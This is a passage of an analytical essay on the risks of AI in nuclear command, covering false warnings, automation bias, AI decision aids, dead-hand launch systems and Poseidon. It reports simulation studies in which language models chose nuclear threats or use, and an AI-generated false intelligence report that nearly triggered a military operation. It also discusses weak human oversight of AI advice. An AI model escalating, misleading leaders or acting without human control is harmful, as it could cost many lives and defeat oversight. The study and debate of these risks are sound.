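However, this calculation goes wrong if one cause makes every step more likely. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each step has a 90% chance in a crisis and a 10% chance in calm times, and that crisis and calm are equally likely. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all five is about 30%. An analyst can also make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, or by overlooking other ways it could happen.

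The amount of warning matters because prevention takes time. If governments need ten years to negotiate a treaty but can see the danger only three years ahead, they have to start negotiating before they see it. Flight tests and large construction projects give some warning, while a software update may give none. Ankit Panda, in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, shows that even evidence of a nuclear explosion can be disputed. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about what the traces meant, and President Truman still appeared to doubt that the Soviets had a bomb well after 1949. Panda thinks that knowledge of a comparable AI breakthrough might also spread slowly. If AI improves step by step while armies adopt it, there may be no single breakthrough to notice.

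### Sorting by function instead of date

In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long places uses of AI on a spectrum from low risk and high benefit to high risk, based on what the software would do within the five functions of nuclear command. He says little about when the risks might arise.

| Place on the spectrum | Use of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Maintenance, logistics and routine software updates (force management) | Closely resembles civilian and other military work |
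| Fairly low | Sorting satellite images, planning bomber routes (planning) | Image sorting is in use already and has caused no trouble so far |
| Fairly low | Combining data on possible attacks (situation monitoring) | The existing process is already highly automated and can also raise false alarms |
| Fairly low | Finding a working path for orders (force direction) | Could restore communications damaged in an attack |
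| Rising with each step | Aids for the president, from a digital binder to an interactive adviser (decision-making) | Nobody yet understands well how human judgment and advanced AI interact |
| High | Redesigning an attack as it unfolds (force direction) | The AI would change which weapons hit which targets |
| Extreme | Deciding on nuclear use without a person (decision-making) | It is unclear whether software could reproduce a leader's judgment |

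The spectrum measures risk against current practice, which is why early warning ranks so favorably. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the existing system. Participants at the roundtable were more worried about the same use. Neither judgment includes an error rate. To settle the question, researchers would have to run old and new systems on the same data and compare their false alarms and missed attacks.

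Sorting risks by the AI's function separates how bad a failure would be from how soon it could occur. Software that classifies images is already in use and fairly safe. A crude program that launches missiles without human involvement would need no new science either, but it would be extremely dangerous. Labelling both "possible now" hides this difference in danger.

However, a tool built for one function can affect another or come to be used for it. Long warns that if AI produces new attack options faster during a crisis, leaders may struggle to consider them, so a fairly safe planning tool can add to the risk in decision-making. The Federation's report also warns of "function creep", in which staff gradually use a support tool for more sensitive decisions. It recommends a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before any such move, since a tool could otherwise go from one of the safest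 uses to one of the most dangerous with no change to its code.

### How trust changes over time

Horowitz explains disagreement among informed people differently. They may be thinking of different stages of the same technology. Horowitz's model has three periods and compares how effective people think a system is with how effective it really is.

In the *automation bias period*, people trust the system more than they should. This is harmless if the excitement fades before anyone deploys the system, but dangerous if an army uses an immature algorithm for early warning and the operators stop looking for errors.

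Disappointments and accidents then lower people's expectations while the technology keeps improving. In this *trust gap period*, people trust the system less than it deserves. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. A nuclear state could likewise reject or ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm in time.

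The third is the *calibrated period*, when experience has brought expectations close to reality. Mistakes from too much or too little trust are least likely in this period.

A pessimist and an optimist can both be right about the same early-warning algorithm if they imagine it at different stages. It may make war more likely in its first years of service but give leaders more time to think after long use. The risk also depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is very quick, AI may become reliable before it causes many accidents, and if progress is very slow, armies may not adopt it. Horowitz thinks the greatest danger lies in between, when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy algorithms that still have serious flaws.

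Horowitz calls the model notional and says there is too little evidence yet to show how AI affects strategic stability. Not every technology goes through a cycle of hype and disappointment; DVD players, for example, simply improved and spread. Accidents can also reverse adoption. The model covers algorithms built for specific tasks, so it is of little use for assessing AGI.

The hardest assumption to accept for nuclear weapons is that people will learn from experience. Drivers learn when to distrust a navigation app because it sometimes sends them the wrong way. Early-warning officers can learn from drills, but real attacks are almost unknown, and a single mistake in the first period could leave no chance to learn from it. Developers also replace AI models often, so officers may have to relearn each time. People at the same command post could also be in different periods. Horowitz and Lauren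 Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it. A newly elected president might be one of them, even if the staff are well calibrated. A small trust gap might then be useful, because people who slightly underrate a good warning algorithm will keep checking it.

### The moving boundary of "AI" and "speculative"

Researchers once thought a computer that could beat people at chess would be intelligent. When computers started winning, people called it programming, and the same happened later with the board game Go. This habit of reserving the name "AI" for what machines cannot yet do is known as the *AI effect*.

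If software stops counting as AI once it is familiar, the sorting of nuclear risks is distorted. AI will always seem about to enter nuclear command and never to be there already, and the risks still called "AI" will be mostly the speculative ones. Horowitz describes this effect but may also make the same mistake. The article says that an algorithm as reliable and explainable as a calculator is unlikely, because it would then be an automated system and not an algorithm. By that definition, AI can never become as trustworthy as a calculator, however much it improves. Naming the method and the task, as in "a neural network that classifies infrared images", is safer because neither changes when the technology becomes ordinary.

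The meaning of "speculative" also varies, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have tried to pin it down. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call a risk speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative because the asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements could show which. Nuclear war is not speculative by this definition, because its probability mostly reflects events nobody can foresee. They do count a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as speculative.

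The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction does not hold. Someone who knew the whole future would put the probability of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, as they would for the asteroid. Some of the unknown facts also exist already, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon. And the probabilities given for nuclear war are hardly well grounded, since two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one.

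The reply is persuasive against drawing a sharp line, but the definition can still identify questions that research could answer. Calling a risk speculative under this definition doesn't show that it deserves little attention. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 because they didn't know whether it would hit Earth and the answer mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so applying their definition to nuclear command goes further than they did.

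### An AI adviser to a president

Suppose a program reads incoming intelligence during a nuclear crisis and offers the president several courses of action, with the pros and cons of each. This program is the last decision aid on Long's spectrum before software that decides alone. Its label depends on which of the seven questions is used to classify it.

| Question | What is known | Likely label |
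|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Models can write plausible advice, but nobody has shown that it is good advice | Immediate for plausible advice, speculative for wise advice |
| Is it fielded or funded? | The Federation's 2025 workshop could not confirm generative AI in NC3 | Distant |
| Would a government choose it? | Promises of human control allow it, but officials may resist | Immediate or distant |
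| Is belief enough? | A president may trust it too much, or an opponent may fear it | Immediate |
| Is there a precedent? | Presidents have long had reference binders, but no known AI adviser in a nuclear crisis | Immediate as an aid, speculative as a trusted adviser |
| How many steps remain? | Few for informal use, many for an approved system | Immediate or distant |
| How much warning? | Staff could begin using a general chatbot unannounced | Immediate |

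The first row has the most direct evidence. Jensen and colleagues gave eight AI models 76 nuclear crisis scenarios and asked them to choose one of five responses, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, and GLM's nuclear choices were almost all threats. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the prompts.

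The scenarios had no correct answers, so these figures do not show that the advice was bad. Human advisers also disagree with one another. But a president who asked only once would not know that the program might have recommended something else a minute later. The experiment also differs from the case in question because the models chose from a fixed list, had no staff to check them and have since been surpassed by newer ones.

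Expectations about timing have also changed. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) recalls RAND's 2018 reasoning that an AI could be an adviser by 2040, and describes AI as already "seeping steadily" into nuclear affairs.

An analyst who worries about a tired official passing on a chatbot's suggestion will call the AI adviser an immediate risk. Someone who means a tested and approved system on the president's tablet will call it distant, because procurement takes years. Someone who means a machine whose judgment a president would be wise to follow may call it speculative. All three could accept every entry in the table's middle column.

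### Facts and criteria

Some disagreements between experts could end if they had the same information, while others would remain because the experts use different criteria. Experiments with officers could change someone's mind about whether officers will catch an AI's mistakes, but no experiment can settle whether to count only fielded systems or also the fear of future ones.

The choice of criterion can greatly change where a risk ranks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The risk of excessive reliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th when the experts chose their top concerns but 20th when they rated severity. The difference between the questions may not explain the whole gap, because every expert could choose any risk as a top concern but rated severity only for risks in their own field.

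Some disputes are about how certain a risk must be before it deserves attention. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who give more weight to the severity of an outcome can agree with Ng that the risk is uncertain and still want to work on it.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes the fullest case for setting speculative risks aside in *If and Then* (2007). He objects to arguments that begin with "if this technology becomes possible" and end by demanding preparations, as though the "if" had already come true. He argues that moral concern is scarce and that people waste it on imagined futures while present technologies go unexamined. A nuclear example of the reasoning he rejects would be that if AI could locate every submarine, deterrence would collapse, so governments must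 redesign their forces now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, make a similar criticism of arguments about human extinction. They would rather study how people and institutions actually use AI than start from the worst possible outcome.

The AI Futures Project answers with the example of COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people considered a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily abroad as in China. One case proves little, and the project also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. Still, Nordmann's criticism works best against people who forget that a risk is conditional. It is much less convincing against someone who remembers this, multiplies a small probability by a very large number of deaths and concludes that the risk is worth some research.

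Some disputes that sound like they are about values are about facts. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the US military to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate. Many participants at the Federation's roundtable also wanted people to keep control, yet the group thought AI in decision support could be extremely risky. Both sides seem to share the criterion of human control, but they probably disagree about whether officers who learn about escalation from a model will still form their own judgment in a crisis. Researchers could test that with officers in war games.

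## False warnings and bad advice to leaders

A leader who keeps full control of nuclear weapons could still start a war by acting on wrong information. Specialists call this risk immediate more often than any other because it requires neither a machine with launch authority nor a technical breakthrough. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) focuses on this risk, which it describes as more mundane than the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses people and escapes their control. Computers have raised false nuclear alarms before, so few people doubt that AI could do it. Experts disagree over whether AI would make such mistakes more or less often than the equipment and advisers leaders already have.

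### From a patch of light to a decision

Information about an attack goes through five steps on its way to a leader: sensor data, assessment, briefing, options and decision. AI could be used at any of them. Suppose a satellite detects a bright patch of infrared light over an enemy missile field, and the cause is harmless.

Software first has to determine whether the light comes from a rocket. Agahi describes how AI could compare the light's infrared signature with those of earlier launches, or detect a pattern typical of a faulty sensor. Either check might end the alarm within seconds. But a program that wasn't trained on this kind of reflection has to match it to the closest example it has, which may be a missile.

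The next step is to assess whether a launch is an attack, since states also fire missiles in tests. Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context to tell the difference. Austin Long, in the essay for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence about how ready the other side's forces are and where they are patrolling. That would help if the other side were quiet, but during an exercise the extra data could make a harmless light look like the start of a war.

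Someone then has to summarize the assessment in a few sentences for the president. A language model could do this in moments, but it might leave out that the radar detected nothing, and the president could not tell from a fluent summary that this was missing.

The options depend on the information in the briefing. Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out more creative solutions. A planning tool that assumes the attack is real might list six ways to retaliate but omit the option of waiting for another radar report.

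By the time the president decides, the original mistake looks well supported because the warning display, assessment, briefing and options all agree, even though they are all based on the same patch of light. The president may have only a few minutes to discover this, and newer missiles could shorten that time. A person may have approved the information at every step, so the government could truthfully say that it kept humans in the loop.

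### What is in use in late 2026

The United States publishes more about its nuclear command than China or Russia does, but the American record still has large gaps. Early warning is already semi-automated, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of the first sorting of satellite images. The military relies on these images to choose nuclear and conventional targets. Long thinks this use of machine learning may even prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

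Agahi describes two projects closer to missile warning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. More recently the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for a system that would combine intelligence from satellites, radar and other sources, and find connections analysts might miss.

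The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, committed the US government to keeping a person involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to warnings and briefings. However, having an officer read an AI summary and pass it on would probably satisfy this commitment.

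China's known promise is narrower. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, which covers the final decision but not the four steps before it. Russia is among the seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to put AI into nuclear command, but he names no Chinese or Russian program, and outsiders know very little about what either country has built.

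Two assessments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In June, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was clearly a lower priority for the Pentagon than AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality".

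The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, counts AI intelligence analysis as part of the nuclear problem because it can affect how leaders read a crisis. Scharre and Depp count it among the uses of AI that the Pentagon is putting ahead of nuclear ones. Both could be right, because the Pentagon may be buying little AI for NC3 itself while AI elsewhere increasingly influences what a president hears. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore doubts that human control means much if the people in control depend on AI assessments, or have to use AI just to keep up.

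### Petrov and the alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alarm as a malfunction. Ground radar had not confirmed any missiles, and he later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

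Relations between the superpowers were very tense at the time, and Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits Petrov's instinct more than any formal procedure, and leaves open whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion when doctrine favoured immediate retaliation.

Oko did not use machine learning. A modern classifier might have done better, because its developers could have trained it on years of data showing sunlit clouds. But training it on simulated wars that began with five missiles might have made it worse.

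The computer analyzed only the light, while Petrov also considered whether an American attack would look like this. He also had reason to distrust Oko, the warning system, which had entered service only the year before. His knowledge of how an American attack would look came from outside the system, and such knowledge may matter most where the system lacks data. Messmer considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

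Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that people who call for a human in the loop presumably picture someone like Petrov. But Petrov is famous because his decision was risky and turned out well. Another officer might have reported an attack. If the missiles had been real, his doubt would have taken up some of the few minutes the Soviet leaders had.

### How much a better alarm would help

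Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows why an officer should doubt even a very accurate alarm. It combines how likely an attack was beforehand with how well the alarm works:

P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack in a given period, d is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f is the chance that it sounds an alarm when there is no attack. As an illustration, suppose p is 1 in 100,000, d is 99% and f is 0.1%. In 100,000 periods there would be about one real attack, which the system would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have only about a 1% chance of being real.

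If AI cut the false alarms tenfold, from about 100 to about 10, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from about 1% to about 9%, but ten out of every eleven alarms would still be false.

| Situation | Chance of attack beforehand | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, old system | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Calm, improved system | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
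| Crisis, old system | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Calm, two independent old systems both sound an alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% each | 91% |

The same alarm from the same machine can be almost certainly false in calm times and probably real in a crisis. AI could therefore be useful for adding data on enemy readiness, as Long suggests, because this would help the system estimate p. But the same evidence could then count twice. Suppose the software raises its estimate because enemy submarines have left port. A president who knows about the submarines, but not that the software has already included them, may treat them as a further reason to believe the alarm.

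The last row shows why the Pentagon wants radar to confirm what infrared satellites detect. The calculation works only if the two systems do not fail for the same reason. AI that merges both sets of data could give them a common weakness, such as a flaw in its training, and two alarms might then provide little more evidence than one.

The benefit of fewer false alarms also depends on how people handle the ones that remain. Suppose the old system produces 100 false alarms and staff catch 99 before they reach the president. The improved system produces only 10, but staff trust it more and catch 9, so one still gets through. If they catch only 8, two reach the president, twice as many as before.

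This can happen even when staff are unbiased. An alarm from the improved system is nine times more likely to be real, so it is reasonable to take it more seriously. Trust also has a benefit, because people who dismiss almost every alarm may dismiss a true one. Michael Horowitz warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government with complete trust in its algorithm might also employ fewer watch officers or remove them from the process altogether.

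### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often check less when a machine helps them. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to point out certain events, the students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid wrongly told students to act, most did, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

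In a study published in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to national security. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to following its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were overconfident, but this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' responses to the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

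Neither study tested missile-warning officers, who might be more careful than students or members of the public because they are professionally trained and know that a mistake could kill millions. But they would have very little time, and Horowitz notes that speed pushes people towards intuitive judgments. The experiments are good evidence that automation bias exists, but they don't measure the catch rates needed for the calculation above.

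A case from the 2026 war with Iran shows how an AI error can get past professionals. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated across the US military that spring, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, but officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation.

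The account depends on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating cites the case to show the limits of human oversight, but it also shows oversight working, since people found the error and stopped the operation. They found it only after the report had spread and forces had begun to prepare. Officers who receive a missile warning would have minutes to find an error and stop a response.

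### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied what language models do when they play the leaders. The first well-known results are dated because they came from models several generations older than today's. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Max Lamparth and colleagues let five models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, led by Lamparth, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive.

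A study from King's College London attracted much more attention in February 2026. In it, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The scenarios included border disputes, competition for scarce resources and threats to a government's survival. The models chose their moves from an escalation ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a type intended for the battlefield. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the violence.

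The 95% figure counts games, and each game gave the models many chances to use a weapon. The 21 games had 329 turns in total, or about 16 each. If every turn had an independent 17% chance of nuclear use, about 95% of games would include it. Real turns are not independent, but the calculation shows how a moderate tendency on each turn can produce a very high figure for whole games. In the single-choice tests by Jensen and colleagues, models picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Those figures include threats, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95%, but the two studies' results may be closer than their headline figures.

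All-out nuclear war was rare in Payne's games. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise reports that model simulations most often result in stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage.

Payne also added random accidents to represent technical failures, miscommunication and unauthorised actions. With a small probability, the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, accepts the purpose but objects that accidents could only escalate. The accidents also began only after a game had reached the nuclear part of the ladder. According to the post's title, all-out war resulted from accidents twice as often as from the models' decisions. That ratio is not very reliable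 because there were so few all-out wars, but it is a reason not to attribute all the escalation to the models.

A more basic objection, made in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, is that any government is unlikely to delegate a launch decision to a model. This is a good reason not to treat 95% as a real-world probability. But a model that often recommends nuclear strikes could still influence a president who keeps the final decision. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

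Payne's games cannot show whether this would happen, because no people took part in the decisions. A more useful experiment would give teams of officials the same crisis, let only some teams consult a model, and compare their choices.

### Accurate information and human blind spots

Advice can be bad even when all the information in it is true. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI can cause a nuclear war by worsening weaknesses in human judgment. One is *psychic numbing*, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths can feel like little more than a statistic. Another is that people focused on an urgent goal, such as saving troops, can neglect consequences that are harder to imagine, such as ruined harvests and mass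 starvation after a nuclear war.

Slovic and Lin rely on a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a major city could end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

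The participants then reconsidered with both strikes as options. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using either weapon rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate by comparison. Some of the change may have come from asking people to think again. Even so, the result is relevant to software that drafts options, since adding an extreme choice could make a less extreme but still terrible one more attractive. Slovic and Lin have a similar worry about a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options.

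*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which describes the underlying research, found these effects particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. It also found that people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as expected American troop deaths rose.

AI matters to Slovic and Lin's argument because it affects how much information leaders receive and how quickly. They imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move. A worried official takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack, but the launchers may only be moving to safer positions. Making the AI more accurate would not correct the official's interpretation.

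The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were ordinary citizens who knew nobody would die. It is good evidence that the menu of options matters, but much weaker evidence that AI would make the menu worse. Human staff can also give a president a misleading menu. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that decision-support systems bring new forms of bias, but it also uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how dangerous human misperception was without such systems.

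### Long's comparison with current practice

In an essay published seven months before Slovic and Lin's article, Austin Long addressed similar concerns. He judged that AI would add only a modest risk of false alarms because machines already do much of the processing in the present system. The United States also has records of many real missile launches, although not of nuclear attacks, and AI could use these records to interpret new signals.

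Long makes a similar comparison for advice, since presidents can already ask their staff for any information they want. Each of Long's steps from the Black Book, the president's paper binder, to an AI adviser can introduce its own kind of error. The errors in the last column below follow from what changes at each step, though Long does not list them.

| Decision aid | What changes | A new way to go wrong |
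|---|---|---|
| Black Book | Nothing; this is the starting point | None |
| The same pages on a tablet | The medium | The device fails, or an enemy tampers with it |
| Three-dimensional displays | How vivid the information is | One option looks better because its picture is more striking |
| Links to databases | The president can look things up without a staff officer | Nobody notices that the president has misunderstood an entry |
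| Software that guesses what the president wants to know | The software chooses some of the information | It guesses wrong and hides something important |
| Software that recommends actions with pros and cons | The software ranks options by criteria set in advance | The criteria do not fit the crisis |

Long asks whether a president would decide better, worse or no differently after getting the same information faster and without a human officer. Nobody has a good answer yet. An officer who fetches a document may mention that it is out of date, but one who is frightened or eager to please may make things worse.

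The small steps weaken any argument that all decision aids are equally dangerous, but they also make it harder to know where to stop. Long does not claim that the last step is safe, and urges considerable caution at each one because research on how human judgment interacts with advanced AI is still at an early stage.

Long's judgment about early warning is mainly about how many false alarms the machine would raise. Slovic and Lin are more concerned with what people do with the information they receive, so a machine with fewer false alarms would address only part of their argument. Participants in the Federation's 2026 roundtable favoured testing people and AI together instead of the model alone. For early warning, this would mean counting the false alarms that officers pass on to the president as well as those the software raises.

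## Handing the launch decision to a machine

Experts disagree more about the danger of giving machines the power to launch nuclear weapons, as in *Dr. Strangelove* and *The Terminator*, than about the danger of false warnings. The defence writer Peter W. Singer, in his June 2026 AI Frontiers article on AI and nuclear war, calls it a speculative fear and thinks no government is likely to hand over the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a country such as Russia could do so to make its threats more believable. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, suggest that the United States may need an automated system of its own.

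"Automated launch" can mean several arrangements, which leave people with very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Who or what decides to fire | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | A machine judges the situation and chooses the response | None known outside films |
| Conditional delegation to a system | A leader chooses responses in advance, and a machine decides when the conditions are met | The proposed American "dead hand" |
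| Delegation to lower commanders | An officer, if leaders have given permission or stopped answering | Perimeter, in most accounts |
| Uncrewed vehicle with nuclear weapons | People, but from a distance or before it leaves | Poseidon |

The experimental study *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls a system automated if it could launch without further human action once someone has turned it on. That definition covers the first two rows, so the machine the study warns about could be quite simple.

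American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the same study. An officer might fire without good reason but might also refuse a bad order, whereas a computer stops only if its programmers have given it a rule for stopping.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

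Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack on the country's leaders, is also called Dead Hand. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, piece together how it worked, mainly from interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. Leaders turn the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
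3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the military's General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system passes launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

In this version, a person still takes the last step, but the officers in the bunker might know little more than that a bomb had exploded and their leaders were silent.

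Former officials disagree about whether Perimeter ever entered service. Some told interviewers that the Soviet Union had studied and possibly built such a system but never deployed it. It is unclear whether they meant Perimeter or a fully automatic version. Others said the system was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said it had been improved and still worked.

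Some accounts also leave out the duty officers. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, write that Perimeter treats a loss of contact with the leadership as a sign of attack and then launches the rockets. If they are right, Perimeter belongs in the second row of the table, and Moscow has already done what Singer thinks no government will do. According to the interviews, however, the Soviet Union automated almost everything but left the final step to a person.

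According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was for the benefit of the Soviet leaders themselves, which would explain why Moscow kept it secret even though a doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. A leader who saw an ambiguous warning would not have to "use or lose" the missiles within minutes, since retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and the leader died. Perimeter may therefore have made a false alarm like the one in 1983 less dangerous, while adding the risk that the system itself would fail.

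The United States has automated parts of its nuclear operations too. A message network that entered service in 1968 could keep sending launch orders after a person had started it, even if the command centres were destroyed. Lowther and McGiffin describe a lesser-known precedent, a device in early B-52 bombers. If enemy defences disabled the crew, it would detonate the nuclear weapons once the aircraft fell below a set altitude. The device was closer to full automation than Perimeter in that nobody had to act at the final step, but it could work only after people had sent the bomber to war.

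### Poseidon and bombers without crews

Uncrewed nuclear weapons already exist. A ballistic missile, for example, has no crew and steers itself after launch. Horowitz and colleagues call it a *delivery vehicle*, which carries the warhead to the target. A *launch platform*, such as a submarine or bomber, fires the delivery vehicle and can return without firing it. Launch platforms have historically had people on board.

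Poseidon, formerly known as Status-6, is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a large nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin described it in 2018 and presented it as an answer to American missile defences. If a Russian commander fires it at a port, the decision to attack is no more automated than with a missile. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by Michael Horowitz, notes that Poseidon could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Either a remote signal or the torpedo's own software would then have to start the attack, with nobody on board to prevent a mistake.

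How much AI Poseidon would use is unclear. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, while the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected its route planning to be simple and reliable. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that it could choose its own target, and Horowitz wrote in 2026 that people still disputed whether the weapon existed and how close it was to deployment. Poseidon is therefore fairly good evidence that Russia is interested in new uncrewed nuclear weapons, but it gives little reason to think Russia would let a machine start a war.

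The torpedo's long travel time would also be a problem, even if a person fully controlled the launch. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, and the two governments might agree to stop fighting before it arrived. Russia could call the torpedo back only through a communications link, which an enemy might hack.

An uncrewed bomber would be a more radical change, because a government could send it on patrol with nuclear weapons before deciding whether to use them. Its attraction is that it could fly longer than a crewed bomber. B-2 crews have flown missions of about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 and could go longer with refuelling. A state that feared losing its bombers on the ground might want to keep some in the air. However, a remote link can fail. When an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran in 2011,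 the Iranian government gained sensitive technology, and it would have gained a warhead too if the drone had been nuclear-armed. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s, so this risk is probably distant.

### Why leaders might keep the decision

Singer's case in AI Frontiers is mostly about politics. Presidents would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, so they would hardly let one choose nuclear war. A democratic leader who proposed it would face a public outcry and probably lose office. Singer thinks authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

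Singer also gives two technical reasons. The first is that an AI trusted with this decision would have to withstand an enemy feeding it misleading data, and developers have found it very hard to make models that robust. The second is the lack of training data on nuclear war.

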